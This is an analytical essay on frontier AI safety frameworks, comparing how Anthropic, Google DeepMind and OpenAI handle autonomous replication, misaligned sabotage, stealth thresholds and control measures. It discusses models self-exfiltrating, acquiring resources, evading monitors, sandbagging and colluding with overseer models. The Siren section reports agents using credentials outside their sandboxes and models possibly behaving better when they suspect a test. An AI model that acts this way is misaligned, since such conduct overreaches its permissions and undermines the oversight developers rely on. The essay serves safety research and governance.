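The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes a different criticism of the pass mark in *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance. It notes that Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude 3 and says it is difficult to quantify what passing half the tasks means for risk to society. IAPS would prefer thresholds stated as an absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI.

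That would be clearer about what matters, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely a self-funding system is to cause a catastrophe, and a test result would be only one part of that estimate. The criticism weakens the case for the fixed rule more than the case for a replication threshold.

### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic removed both the rule and the threshold in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. The new "Model Autonomy checkpoint" was the ability to do a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic described these tasks as possible precursors to full replication or to automated AI research.

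The checkpoint was as difficult as the 2023 threshold, but reaching it had lighter consequences. A model that reached the old threshold needed ASL-3 protections, whereas one that reached the checkpoint prompted more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, by that point. The checkpoint was also narrower. It did not require the model to obtain money or computing power, so the resource assumption had gone, although the word "replication" remained.

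Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It now believed that these capabilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3 protections.

This is a good reason for abandoning the 2023 threshold, but not for having no replication threshold at all. A model that could pass three of five short exercises, with a funded account and ten tries at each, was not obviously dangerous. But Anthropic could have raised the threshold to the higher level it had already sketched for ASL-4. The 2024 policy still listed systems that generate revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations" among the risks that the checkpoint was meant to help manage.

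Anthropic said it would update its list of thresholds to consider additional risks once a model reached the checkpoint. It named autonomous replication as one capability that might deserve similar attention to automated research. But the threshold table in Anthropic's current policy has no row for replication, and the changelog gives only the explanation from 2024.

Anthropic seems to have shifted its attention from AI systems that run outside a company to systems that work inside one. When it revised its security standard in May 2025, it said that the dangers behind one of its AI research thresholds mostly involved "autonomous internal sabotage" and did not generally depend on theft of the model's weights. A system sabotaging Anthropic from inside would already have computers and would not need to earn money. The current policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems that organisations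 rely on heavily.

### Google DeepMind's unexplained removal

Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level from its framework between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Google DeepMind (2025) lists three areas of misuse: weapons, cyber attacks and machine learning research. Two levels still have "autonomy" in their names, one for carrying out cyber attacks and one for automating AI research, but neither requires a model to find its own resources.

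Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, describes three main changes: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for protecting released models, and an approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It does not mention that the autonomy level was removed.

In 2024 Google DeepMind listed replication under misuse and left misaligned AI for future work. In 2025 it added levels for a model's ability to notice its circumstances and get around basic oversight. It may have dropped replication because it seemed a poor fit for either half of the new framework, since replication is not an attack in itself and does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. The company may also have decided that replication was too unlikely, or too hard to test, to justify a level.

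The autonomy level never had much practical force. Version 1.0 described several grades of security and deployment protection but did not assign any of them to particular levels. Google DeepMind planned to do that later, and aimed to have the whole framework in operation by early 2025. It had applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0 by February 2025, when version 2.0 dropped the autonomy level just as the framework was coming into full use.

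Traces of the idea remain in version 3.1. Google DeepMind says that its security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", meaning copying its own weights out of the company. When it explains why a model that can automate AI research needs exceptional security, it refers to an actor "(or AI systems)" with enough computing power, whereas in version 2.0 it mentioned only an actor. So Google DeepMind now allows that an AI system could control the computing power, but it has no level for a model's ability to acquire it.

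### OpenAI's three-way split

OpenAI divided Model autonomy into three parts in version 2 of its framework. Self-improvement kept its thresholds and safeguards as a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which have no High or Critical levels.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a High-level danger, such as a cyber attack. This includes deceiving people where necessary. OpenAI defines replication separately, as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist being shut down, obtain the resources to keep operating and grow, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The ability counts whether the model is told to do this or does so on its own initiative, but only if it does not also use capabilities from the Tracked Categories.

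The new definition is harder to meet than the old one. In 2023 a model could reach Critical by supporting itself at a profit and making copies of itself, even if all its work was legal. Under the 2025 definition it also has to cause severe harm. A model could also qualify under the old category if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, but neither the Tracked nor the Research Categories name that ability.

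OpenAI says long-range autonomy and replication are not Tracked Categories because their threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how a capability would lead to harm, are "not yet sufficiently mature". It says both could qualify in future. For all its Research Categories, it commits to developing the threat models, improving the tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results periodically.

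The practical difference is still large. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have stopped further development if a model could profitably survive and replicate, unless OpenAI's protections lowered the risk. Version 2 lists only one response to replication, which is to make it a Tracked Category, and OpenAI does not say what finding would lead it to do so. The rule for long-range autonomy is more definite. If a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

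### Does replication fail the five criteria?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI does not say which criteria replication fails, but its definitions allow a rough assessment.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How replication fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Partly meets it: the path to many copies is clear, the path from there to severe harm is less so |
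| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Weak: testers can measure single steps, but hardly long-term survival |
| Severe | A plausible way for the capability to kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Doubtful without other dangerous skills |
| Net new | Existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Probably meets it |
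| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to undo | Meets it if nobody can shut the system down |

Replication alone would have difficulty causing severe harm. If each copy of a model caused $100,000 of losses a year through petty fraud, $200 billion of damage would take two million copies. At $10 an hour, running them all year would cost about $175 billion, and a customer renting that many machines would be hard to overlook. At $1 an hour, they would cost $17.5 billion, which is still enormous but leaves far more profit. Whether replication alone can cause severe harm therefore depends heavily on the price of computing power.

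Autonomous replication could satisfy "net new" even though self-spreading computer worms have existed for decades and criminals have long assembled networks of hijacked machines. Those programs could not look for work, negotiate with a supplier or devise a new plan when the old one failed, so with the tools of 2021 a person had to do these things.

Whether autonomous replication meets the last criterion depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold. If people could still stop the system with focused effort, as in Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4, the harm would be neither immediate nor beyond remedy. OpenAI seemed to have something worse in mind in 2023, when it wrote that controlling a model that had replicated or escaped "would be very difficult" and that the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

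OpenAI probably left replication out of its thresholds mainly because it is hard to measure. A full test would mean releasing a model onto the internet and letting it commit fraud for six months to see how many copies it made, which OpenAI could hardly do. It could test the separate steps, but those tests would not show how banks, cloud companies and the police would respond. How long a system survived could depend heavily on how alert they were, so the threshold would partly measure society's defences.

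This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI applies it inconsistently. It tracks self-improvement because it considers the risk plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", but also says the consequences of rapid AI progress would be hard to predict. The path from faster research to thousands of deaths is no better understood than the path from self-funding copies to the same harm. The better argument for treating the two differently is that a developer can observe its own research speeding up, but would want to prevent its model from escaping rather than wait to observe an escape.

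The five criteria reflect what OpenAI can track as much as what it should worry about, so they can exclude a dangerous capability because it is hard to measure. OpenAI addresses this with the Research Category, which keeps money and attention on the problem until better tests exist. That is reasonable as long as the research produces those tests. OpenAI can use its planned revision to decide whether replication now meets the criteria.

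### Can models support themselves?

Tests of the separate steps of replication existed before the first frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its 2023 tasks. That year it also published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study that gave four simple agents twelve tasks related to replication. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others.

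The UK AI Security Institute built a much larger set of tasks in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for a long time. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups, many with easier and harder versions, and tested five leading models on them.

The best of the five was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and other services use, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the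 models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly and might soon be able to do so, particularly with human help.

These results support Anthropic's decision to drop its original threshold. The institute's tasks differed from Anthropic's, but it also allowed ten attempts. A model that does well in 15 of 20 groups would probably have passed at least half of a list like Anthropic's, though it would have fallen just short of half on the hardest versions. Anthropic's rule could therefore have required ASL-3 protections for a model that the institute did not consider a credible threat.

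The same results weaken the case for having no threshold at all. The models' shortcomings in early 2025 were fairly specific, and the gap between the easier and harder versions shows how a developer could set a higher bar, by requiring success on the hardest tasks without ten attempts or a funded account. Human help also matters, because if identity checks are the main obstacle, an accomplice with a passport and a bank account could remove it in an afternoon, and the system might not need any human help after that.

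Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old. Newer models are far stronger in some of the areas that RepliBench covers, as Astra's attacks on well-protected software in OpenAI's tests show. Those skills help most with getting past security and much less with earning a steady income or maintaining a business relationship for months. A 2026 model would probably score well above the 2025 results, but a high score on short tasks would not establish whether it could survive long term.

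METR approached that question by analysis instead of testing. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers whether AI agents outside human control could acquire enough money and computing power to grow into a large population, and whether the authorities could then shut them down. It found no decisive barrier to replication on that scale. This is weaker than a prediction that it will happen, because several obstacles can be hard to overcome together even if none is decisive. But it counts against any argument that companies can ignore replication because banks and cloud providers are certain to stop it.

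### Would a replication threshold add anything?

One can argue that a separate threshold for replication would only add paperwork, because replication multiplies harms that the frameworks already cover. If a model is harmless, its copies are mostly a nuisance. Copies of a model that can design weapons or break into power stations are dangerous chiefly because of those skills, which have their own thresholds. On this view, a developer that protects such a model well enough against misuse will also have made it harder for anyone to steal the model and for the model to escape.

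This argument works best for a model that is above another threshold, and is less convincing for one that is a little below several. Such a model might have ordinary security and few restrictions, because each finding that it is below a threshold assumes that an attacker has limited money or that a developer controls the computers. Those assumptions would no longer hold if the model could pay for a thousand copies of itself. Google DeepMind recognised this in 2024, when it worried about activity that a lack of resources could not limit.

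Timing is another reason to have a threshold. A company that discovers too late that its chatbot helps novices make weapons can still withdraw it the same day, but it cannot withdraw a system that pays for its own servers in several countries. Noticing late is therefore unusually harmful, which would justify an early and somewhat oversensitive warning like Anthropic's 2023 threshold. However, a warning that comes years too soon places a real burden on the developer, and people may learn to disregard it.

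A useful threshold would require protections that are in place before copies are running elsewhere, because account bans and usage monitoring cannot reach them after that. These protections are security strong enough to keep the weights inside the company, limits on what a model can buy or connect to, and arrangements with cloud providers for finding and stopping unauthorised copies. The three companies already do some of the first two for other reasons. A published threshold would help most with the third, which depends on outsiders, because cloud providers have little reason to prepare for models that pay for their own servers if developers do not say when to expect them.

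A higher threshold based on what a model would need is still possible, even though Anthropic's old rule was too easy to meet and OpenAI is right that the complete path to severe harm remains hard to test. The threshold could require a model to run for three months on a fixed starting sum of, say, $5,000 and end with more money than it began with, in a realistic simulation with working identity checks and people trying to shut it down. Such a test would be expensive and imperfect, but it would at least specify the starting resources, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind left out, and require the model to obtain the rest, which Anthropic's test largely did not.

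## What access do the thresholds for misaligned models assume?

To reach the old replication thresholds, an AI system had to find its own money and computers. The companies' current provisions for misaligned models mostly assume that the system already has the computing power, accounts and files it needs, because its developer provided them for its work. The companies now worry more about a system misusing this access unnoticed than about one acquiring resources for itself.

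### Anthropic's threshold for systems people rely on

Anthropic's threshold for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

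Reliance and access depend on what an organisation has done with a system, while only autonomy and subterfuge are properties of the system itself. Anthropic heads this column of its policy "Capability or usage threshold", and usage matters more here than for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not define "sensitive assets", but for now it has in mind systems used extensively inside major AI companies, which could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, or the evidence about their own safety. Later the threshold may also apply to systems in government.

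Moderate ability is enough because the access already gives the model much of what it needs. A system that helps train its successor might only need to alter some data or omit a worrying result from a summary. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 sketch of a higher replication level required a model to survive in the real world indefinitely.

Suppose a furniture shop and an AI company use the same model. The shop has it write product descriptions, while the AI company lets it change training code and relies on its summaries of safety tests. Only the AI company's system could be above the threshold for misaligned models, and the company could bring it back under by withdrawing those permissions. That would not change whether the model crosses Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

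This makes the threshold more realistic but harder to monitor. A company can cross it without training or releasing a new model, by giving its agents access to one more system each month. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses misalignment risks well above those it has already analysed. That promise suits a new model better than an existing model that has been given new permissions. OpenAI is clearer, since a significant change in how it deploys an existing model can require a new assessment.

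In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the danger is under control. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent more limited misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use.

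The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it also gives Claude the kind of access that Anthropic's threshold describes, because a misaligned model could use the review to mislead readers. More broadly, Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

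### Google DeepMind's stealth level

Google DeepMind bases its Stealth and Situational Awareness level on a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting (situational awareness) and to get around basic oversight (stealth). A model reaches the level if these abilities mean that, without further protections, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

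The definition does not mention access, but its last condition implies that the model has some. A chatbot with no tools might recognise a test and hide its intentions, but it would have few ways to undermine anyone's control. Google DeepMind addresses access in its rules for high-risk internal deployments, such as using the model to automate AI research.

In version 3.0, the corresponding rules for AI research applied to "large scale" internal deployments. "High-risk" is a better criterion than "large scale" because one agent that controls a security system can do more damage than many agents that summarise meetings.

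The stealth level comes from two levels in version 3.0 for instrumental reasoning, which means working out which steps would help to achieve a goal. The first had almost the same wording as the present level. The second covered a model that might undermine human control even while Google DeepMind monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. The company suggested automated monitoring of the model's reasoning for the first level and left the response to the second for "future work". It called the whole approach "illustrative only" and included no rules for accepting the risk.

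Version 3.1 turned the first level into a Tracked Capability Level, with periodic risk assessments and rules for release. It dropped the second level and merged misalignment and machine learning research into one domain. Google DeepMind now expects the risk from misalignment to become severe at its AI research levels, and uses the stealth level to mark where that risk may begin.

In a review, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, presumes that the company merged the two because they have similar threat models and need similar protections. The connection is plausible, since a model that does AI research has many chances to tamper with its successors. But a model that can hide its intentions from every monitor and is mediocre at AI research would have matched the second level under version 3.0, at least as an illustration, and matches only the level for significant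 harm under version 3.1.

The review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The phrase "cannot rule out" is at least cautious, because weak evidence puts a model above the level.

The rules for release are less cautious. Google DeepMind can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have propensities that would lead to significant harm. But a model at this level may, by definition, be able to recognise its situation and get around basic oversight, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than usual.

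### How OpenAI manages without a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment. Once a model is dangerous enough in another area, such as hacking, OpenAI considers how a misaligned model could cause the same harm by itself. OpenAI then writes a safeguards report, which must address every plausible known route to that harm with at least one of five claims.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Evidence it might use |
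|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task alone | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm even without instructions | Attempts to provoke deception, reports from past use |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors stop harmful actions in time | Testers who play a hostile agent |
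| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Attempts to break through the restrictions |

In this scheme, OpenAI can support the last claim by limiting a model's access to the internet, credentials and files, and its ability to keep information between tasks. It can also run "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to bypass simpler versions of OpenAI's real controls. OpenAI gets some warning if the model succeeds, and a model that fails will probably not get past the real controls either.

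The first and last claims become harder to defend as models improve. Astra worked for 29 hours to break out of a browser, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it was unable to hack on its own. A model with such skills may also be able to get access that nobody gave it, which makes limits on its permissions weaker evidence of what it can reach. OpenAI would then have to depend more on the model's alignment and on oversight.

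Two of OpenAI's Research Categories concern models that would undermine this evidence. One is sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real conditions. OpenAI responds by finding a way around it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. The other, "Undermining Safeguards", includes a model colluding with the models that oversee it and planting weaknesses in safeguard code. This resembles the sabotage in Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI does not specify who would have given the model access to the code.

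OpenAI's framework requires no report on misalignment for a model that falls just short of High in every Tracked Category, even if the model runs the company's monitoring systems. Anthropic's threshold requires only moderate ability, so it could cover that model. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of connecting misalignment to particular harms, so OpenAI has something definite to rule out in a safeguards report.

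### Loss of control in OpenAI's legal document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has levels for misaligned behaviour. It defines loss of control as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

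| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained work | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

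The third tier resembles the level that Google DeepMind dropped, except that the model must also be better than the best experts. A model with average skills but an exceptional ability to conceal things does not fit any of the tiers well. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

One of the examples for the third tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This repeats the older idea of replication, but OpenAI now treats a model that can acquire its own resources as one sign of an extremely capable system, and no longer as a threshold that could halt development.

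| Provision | Access | People's reliance on the model | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Organisation that uses the model, extensive (stated) | Heavy (stated) | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge (stated) |
| Google DeepMind, stealth level | Organisation that uses the model (implied), amount silent | Silent | Situational awareness and stealth (stated) |
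| OpenAI, tier 2 | Organisation that uses the model (implied), amount silent | Silent | Expert-level work and evasion of monitors (stated) |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | Silent | Silent | Superior work, evasion and, in an example, its own resources (stated) |

### Do models stay within the access they have?

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives Claude models routine work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers weakened each sandbox and put something outside it that would help with the task.

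Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes. The model gets an ordinary system administration job, which in some scenarios is impossible to finish inside the sandbox. Files, login credentials or an imitation of an internet service are outside it. Some prompts stress urgency or tell the model to search thoroughly, but none permits it to leave. The sandboxes' flaws are easy to find, so the results mostly reflect what a model chooses to do rather than how well it can hack.

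Anthropic counts three things: whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The third is "misaligned use". Published rates differ widely depending on which of the three is counted.

Four recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached or looked outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but went on to misaligned use far less often. The table combines those rates with figures from a closely related test of more than 1,800 scenarios, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two columns are only roughly comparable because that test may not have used the same scenarios.

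| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Recent models | 3.1% to 5.1% (without Haiku 5.5) | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Anthropic cannot fully explain the improvement. It credits part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this training is not enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result.

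Another possibility is that the newer models are better at noticing tests. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four recent models said they suspected a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, against 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic does not know whether suspicion makes the models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care. If suspicion makes them more careful, they could behave worse when they believe the work is real. The same problem applies to Google DeepMind's stealth level.

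Part of the problem was that nobody had told the models where the limits were. According to a statement from Anthropic quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the recent models went outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer when the researchers described it and set out six rules. Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The access a model has been given therefore depends partly on what its developer has written down, and a developer that leaves the limits vague will find it harder to say when a model has exceeded them.

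Siren tests for a less serious failure than sabotage. In a typical case of misaligned use, the agent is overeager to finish its task, so it reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, treating this as permitted by the task. A model trying to corrupt its successor's training might behave perfectly in these scenarios, because misusing a credential to finish a maintenance task would not be worth the risk of discovery.

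Anthropic warns that the rates do not estimate how often models do this in real use, where openings are presumably much rarer. The number of openings depends on how heavily an organisation uses its agents. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in a thousand offers such an opening. At the rate for Mythos 5, agents would misuse 258 of those 1,000 openings a day, and at 0.6% they would misuse six. A company that ran 10,000 tasks a day at the lower rate would have one case about every 17 days. Most cases would probably be harmless, but the effect of scale is a good reason for Anthropic to include heavy reliance in its threshold.

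Clubic reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that three Claude models had got into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error at its partner Irregular. The incidents showed that a model's real access can be wider than its developer intended, though they were not sabotage of the kind in Anthropic's threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

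### What the change gains and loses

The new approach is closer to how companies use AI. Anthropic's internal agents already have computers and accounts, so they don't need to pass a bank's identity checks or find paying clients. Access granted by the developer is also easier to study, because the developer can set traps in ordinary work and examine its own logs. It can then respond to a bad result by removing a permission.

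Anthropic's threshold fits poorly once a copy of a model has escaped and is running elsewhere. Nobody relies on an escaped copy or has given it access to sensitive assets, so it could fall outside the threshold just when its developer could no longer monitor it or switch it off. Google DeepMind covers such a copy only through its security measures, and OpenAI only through its research category for replication and one example in an exploratory tier.

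Siren has the same limit. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox is still contained by a second one. This is the responsible way to run the test, but it means the result cannot show whether the agent could have kept itself running on the open internet.

Controlling the access a developer gives a model deals with both dangers as long as the controls work, because an escape would normally begin with that access. If the controls fail, or a thief takes the weights, the developer needs to know how long the model could last without it, and a test of the model's behaviour inside the company does not measure that.

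I think the companies were right to put given access first, since it is the more likely source of trouble in the near term.

Replication tests could still supplement that work for the models where it matters most. For example, a developer could run them when it found a model repeatedly using access without permission.

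## How do these assumptions shape testing and safeguards?

A developer has to decide how thoroughly to test a model against a threshold and, once the model has crossed it, whom to keep out. Both decisions depend on what resources the developer assumes the actor has. An afternoon of questions reveals little about what a patient criminal group could do with the same model in six months, and protections that would stop a lone thief may not stop an intelligence agency.

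### Trying as hard as an outsider would

In a misuse test, the company's staff stand in for attackers. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract. Its testers therefore use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). They should also test with the access OpenAI expects people to have. For example, if it plans to release a model's weights, they should fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), because anyone with the weights could do the same.

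These rules cover the quality of the testing effort better than the quantity, since OpenAI doesn't specify how many hours, attempts or tokens testers get. This matters most for its automated tests, which have preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores lower, the company's Safety Advisory Group can stop testing. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a session with human experts, but if the automated test's budget is too small, the model might score too low to prompt one.

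Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, when the point of testing is to find an upper bound. He recommends that testers add a safety buffer to the result, equal to a cautious estimate of how much the score could rise with better techniques. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but doesn't mention a buffer. Stein-Perlman also notes that the 2023 framework promised tests on models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and says OpenAI ignored that promise.

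Anthropic's early method used 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities and called for a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements to match the effort expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

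Giving testers a fixed percentage of the training budget also means that they get more to spend on costlier models, even if the criminals they are imitating have no more money. At 1%, they would have $1 million for a model that cost $100 million and $20 million for one that cost $2 billion. A rule based on the attacker avoids this problem but is harder to enforce, because an auditor could check whether a company had spent 1% more easily than whether it had tried as hard as a terrorist group would.

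Version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, required Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Anthropic had to assume that an attacker might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, so it tested models without safety training. It also had to allow for later improvements in technique, but only those available to "a moderately resourced group", which excluded any that required confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

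Testing rules can contain a resource assumption that is missing from the threshold itself. Anthropic's current policy has no comparable rule. The company now says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Why AI research is different

Google DeepMind wants its risk assessments to be conservative because outsiders may try harder than its own testers. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does. For that reason, it may count its own progress as evidence alongside tests.

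This distinction is reasonable. Google DeepMind has no experience of making biological weapons, but it has large teams that try to improve AI every day, with more chips than almost anyone else. If they cannot get a model to speed up their research, a small outside group with the same model probably can't either. Cyber attacks fall between these two cases. A developer's security staff can learn a lot from using a model, but they are few compared with all the criminals who might try it.

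The exception has limits even for AI research. Google DeepMind expects faster progress to come from models built into a company's way of working, and a rival might have found a better way of working. Staff may also have to use a model for months before anyone can tell a real acceleration from a temporary run of good results, and by then the model has already had access to sensitive research. A company can test a model before staff start using it, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of evidence.

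### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a success. Then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | About 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who made ten attempts would probably see ten failures and might report that the model cannot do the task. But an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%.

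If the user can't recognise a success, her chance falls back to 1%, as in the weather station example. With an imperfect check, her chance is somewhere in between. If the check passes every good result and 1% of the bad ones, about five good results and five bad ones will pass out of the 500, so her chance of picking a good one from those that pass is roughly even.

A test that requires only one success in many attempts suits cyber attacks better than biology. Hackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked by whether they got into the system, but someone following a laboratory protocol may use up materials and wait weeks before learning that it has failed.

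The attempts may also not be independent. Two models could both average 1% on a set of 100 tasks, one by solving each task about once in 100 attempts and the other by solving one task every time and the rest never. With 500 attempts per task, the first model would solve about 99 tasks and the second would still solve only one. A reader cannot tell from the average score which of the two a developer has built.

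### How the budget changes a result

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was tested with several different budgets. Its system card describes 15 "cyber ranges", in which a model attacks an imitation network from start to finish. The model gets 16 trials at each range and passes if it succeeds at least once. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15.

By this rule, a model with only a 5% chance of success in each trial would pass 56% of the time. A fail also doesn't rule out some ability, since a model with a 17% success rate would still fail all 16 trials about 5% of the time. In two scenarios, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed, two later GPT-5.2 models failed, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed again. The GPT-5.2 models may have been worse at those tasks, or they may have had a low success rate and failed by chance.

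OpenAI used a stricter measure for CVE-Bench, a test in which models find and exploit flaws in web applications. It ran each challenge three times and reported the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI measured consistency because it affects an attacker's costs and the chance of evading defenders who look for large numbers of attempts. One success in 16 is a good measure for a patient attacker whom nobody is watching, while the single-attempt rate is better for one whose first failure would raise an alarm. The choice of measure can make a large difference, as it did in Irregular's later tests of Astra.

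The software around a model is also one of its resources. The testing company Irregular let GPT-5.3-Codex take up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. Irregular ran this model in OpenAI's coding program and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in software Irregular had built.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks on networks | 86% | 100% |
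| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

The older model did at least as well in every category, even though OpenAI considered GPT-5.3-Codex a clear step up on the cyber ranges. Irregular's software may explain part of the difference, although the models' training also differed. Hints can matter as much as software. Earlier models could complete one of the cyber ranges only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need them.

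A developer could publish a model's success rate at several budgets instead of choosing one. If a model succeeded 2% of the time with $10 of computing power, 20% with $1,000 and 60% with $100,000, readers could use the figure for the attacker they were worried about. This would be especially useful for OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which don't specify a budget.

### Who might steal the model?

After a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide how well to guard the weights. RAND's security levels run from 1 to 5, and each higher level should stop a more capable thief. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels.

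| Capability | Recommended security | Reason for not asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Low to medium resourced actors, who gain most, are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Cyber attacks | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation limit the damage from a theft |
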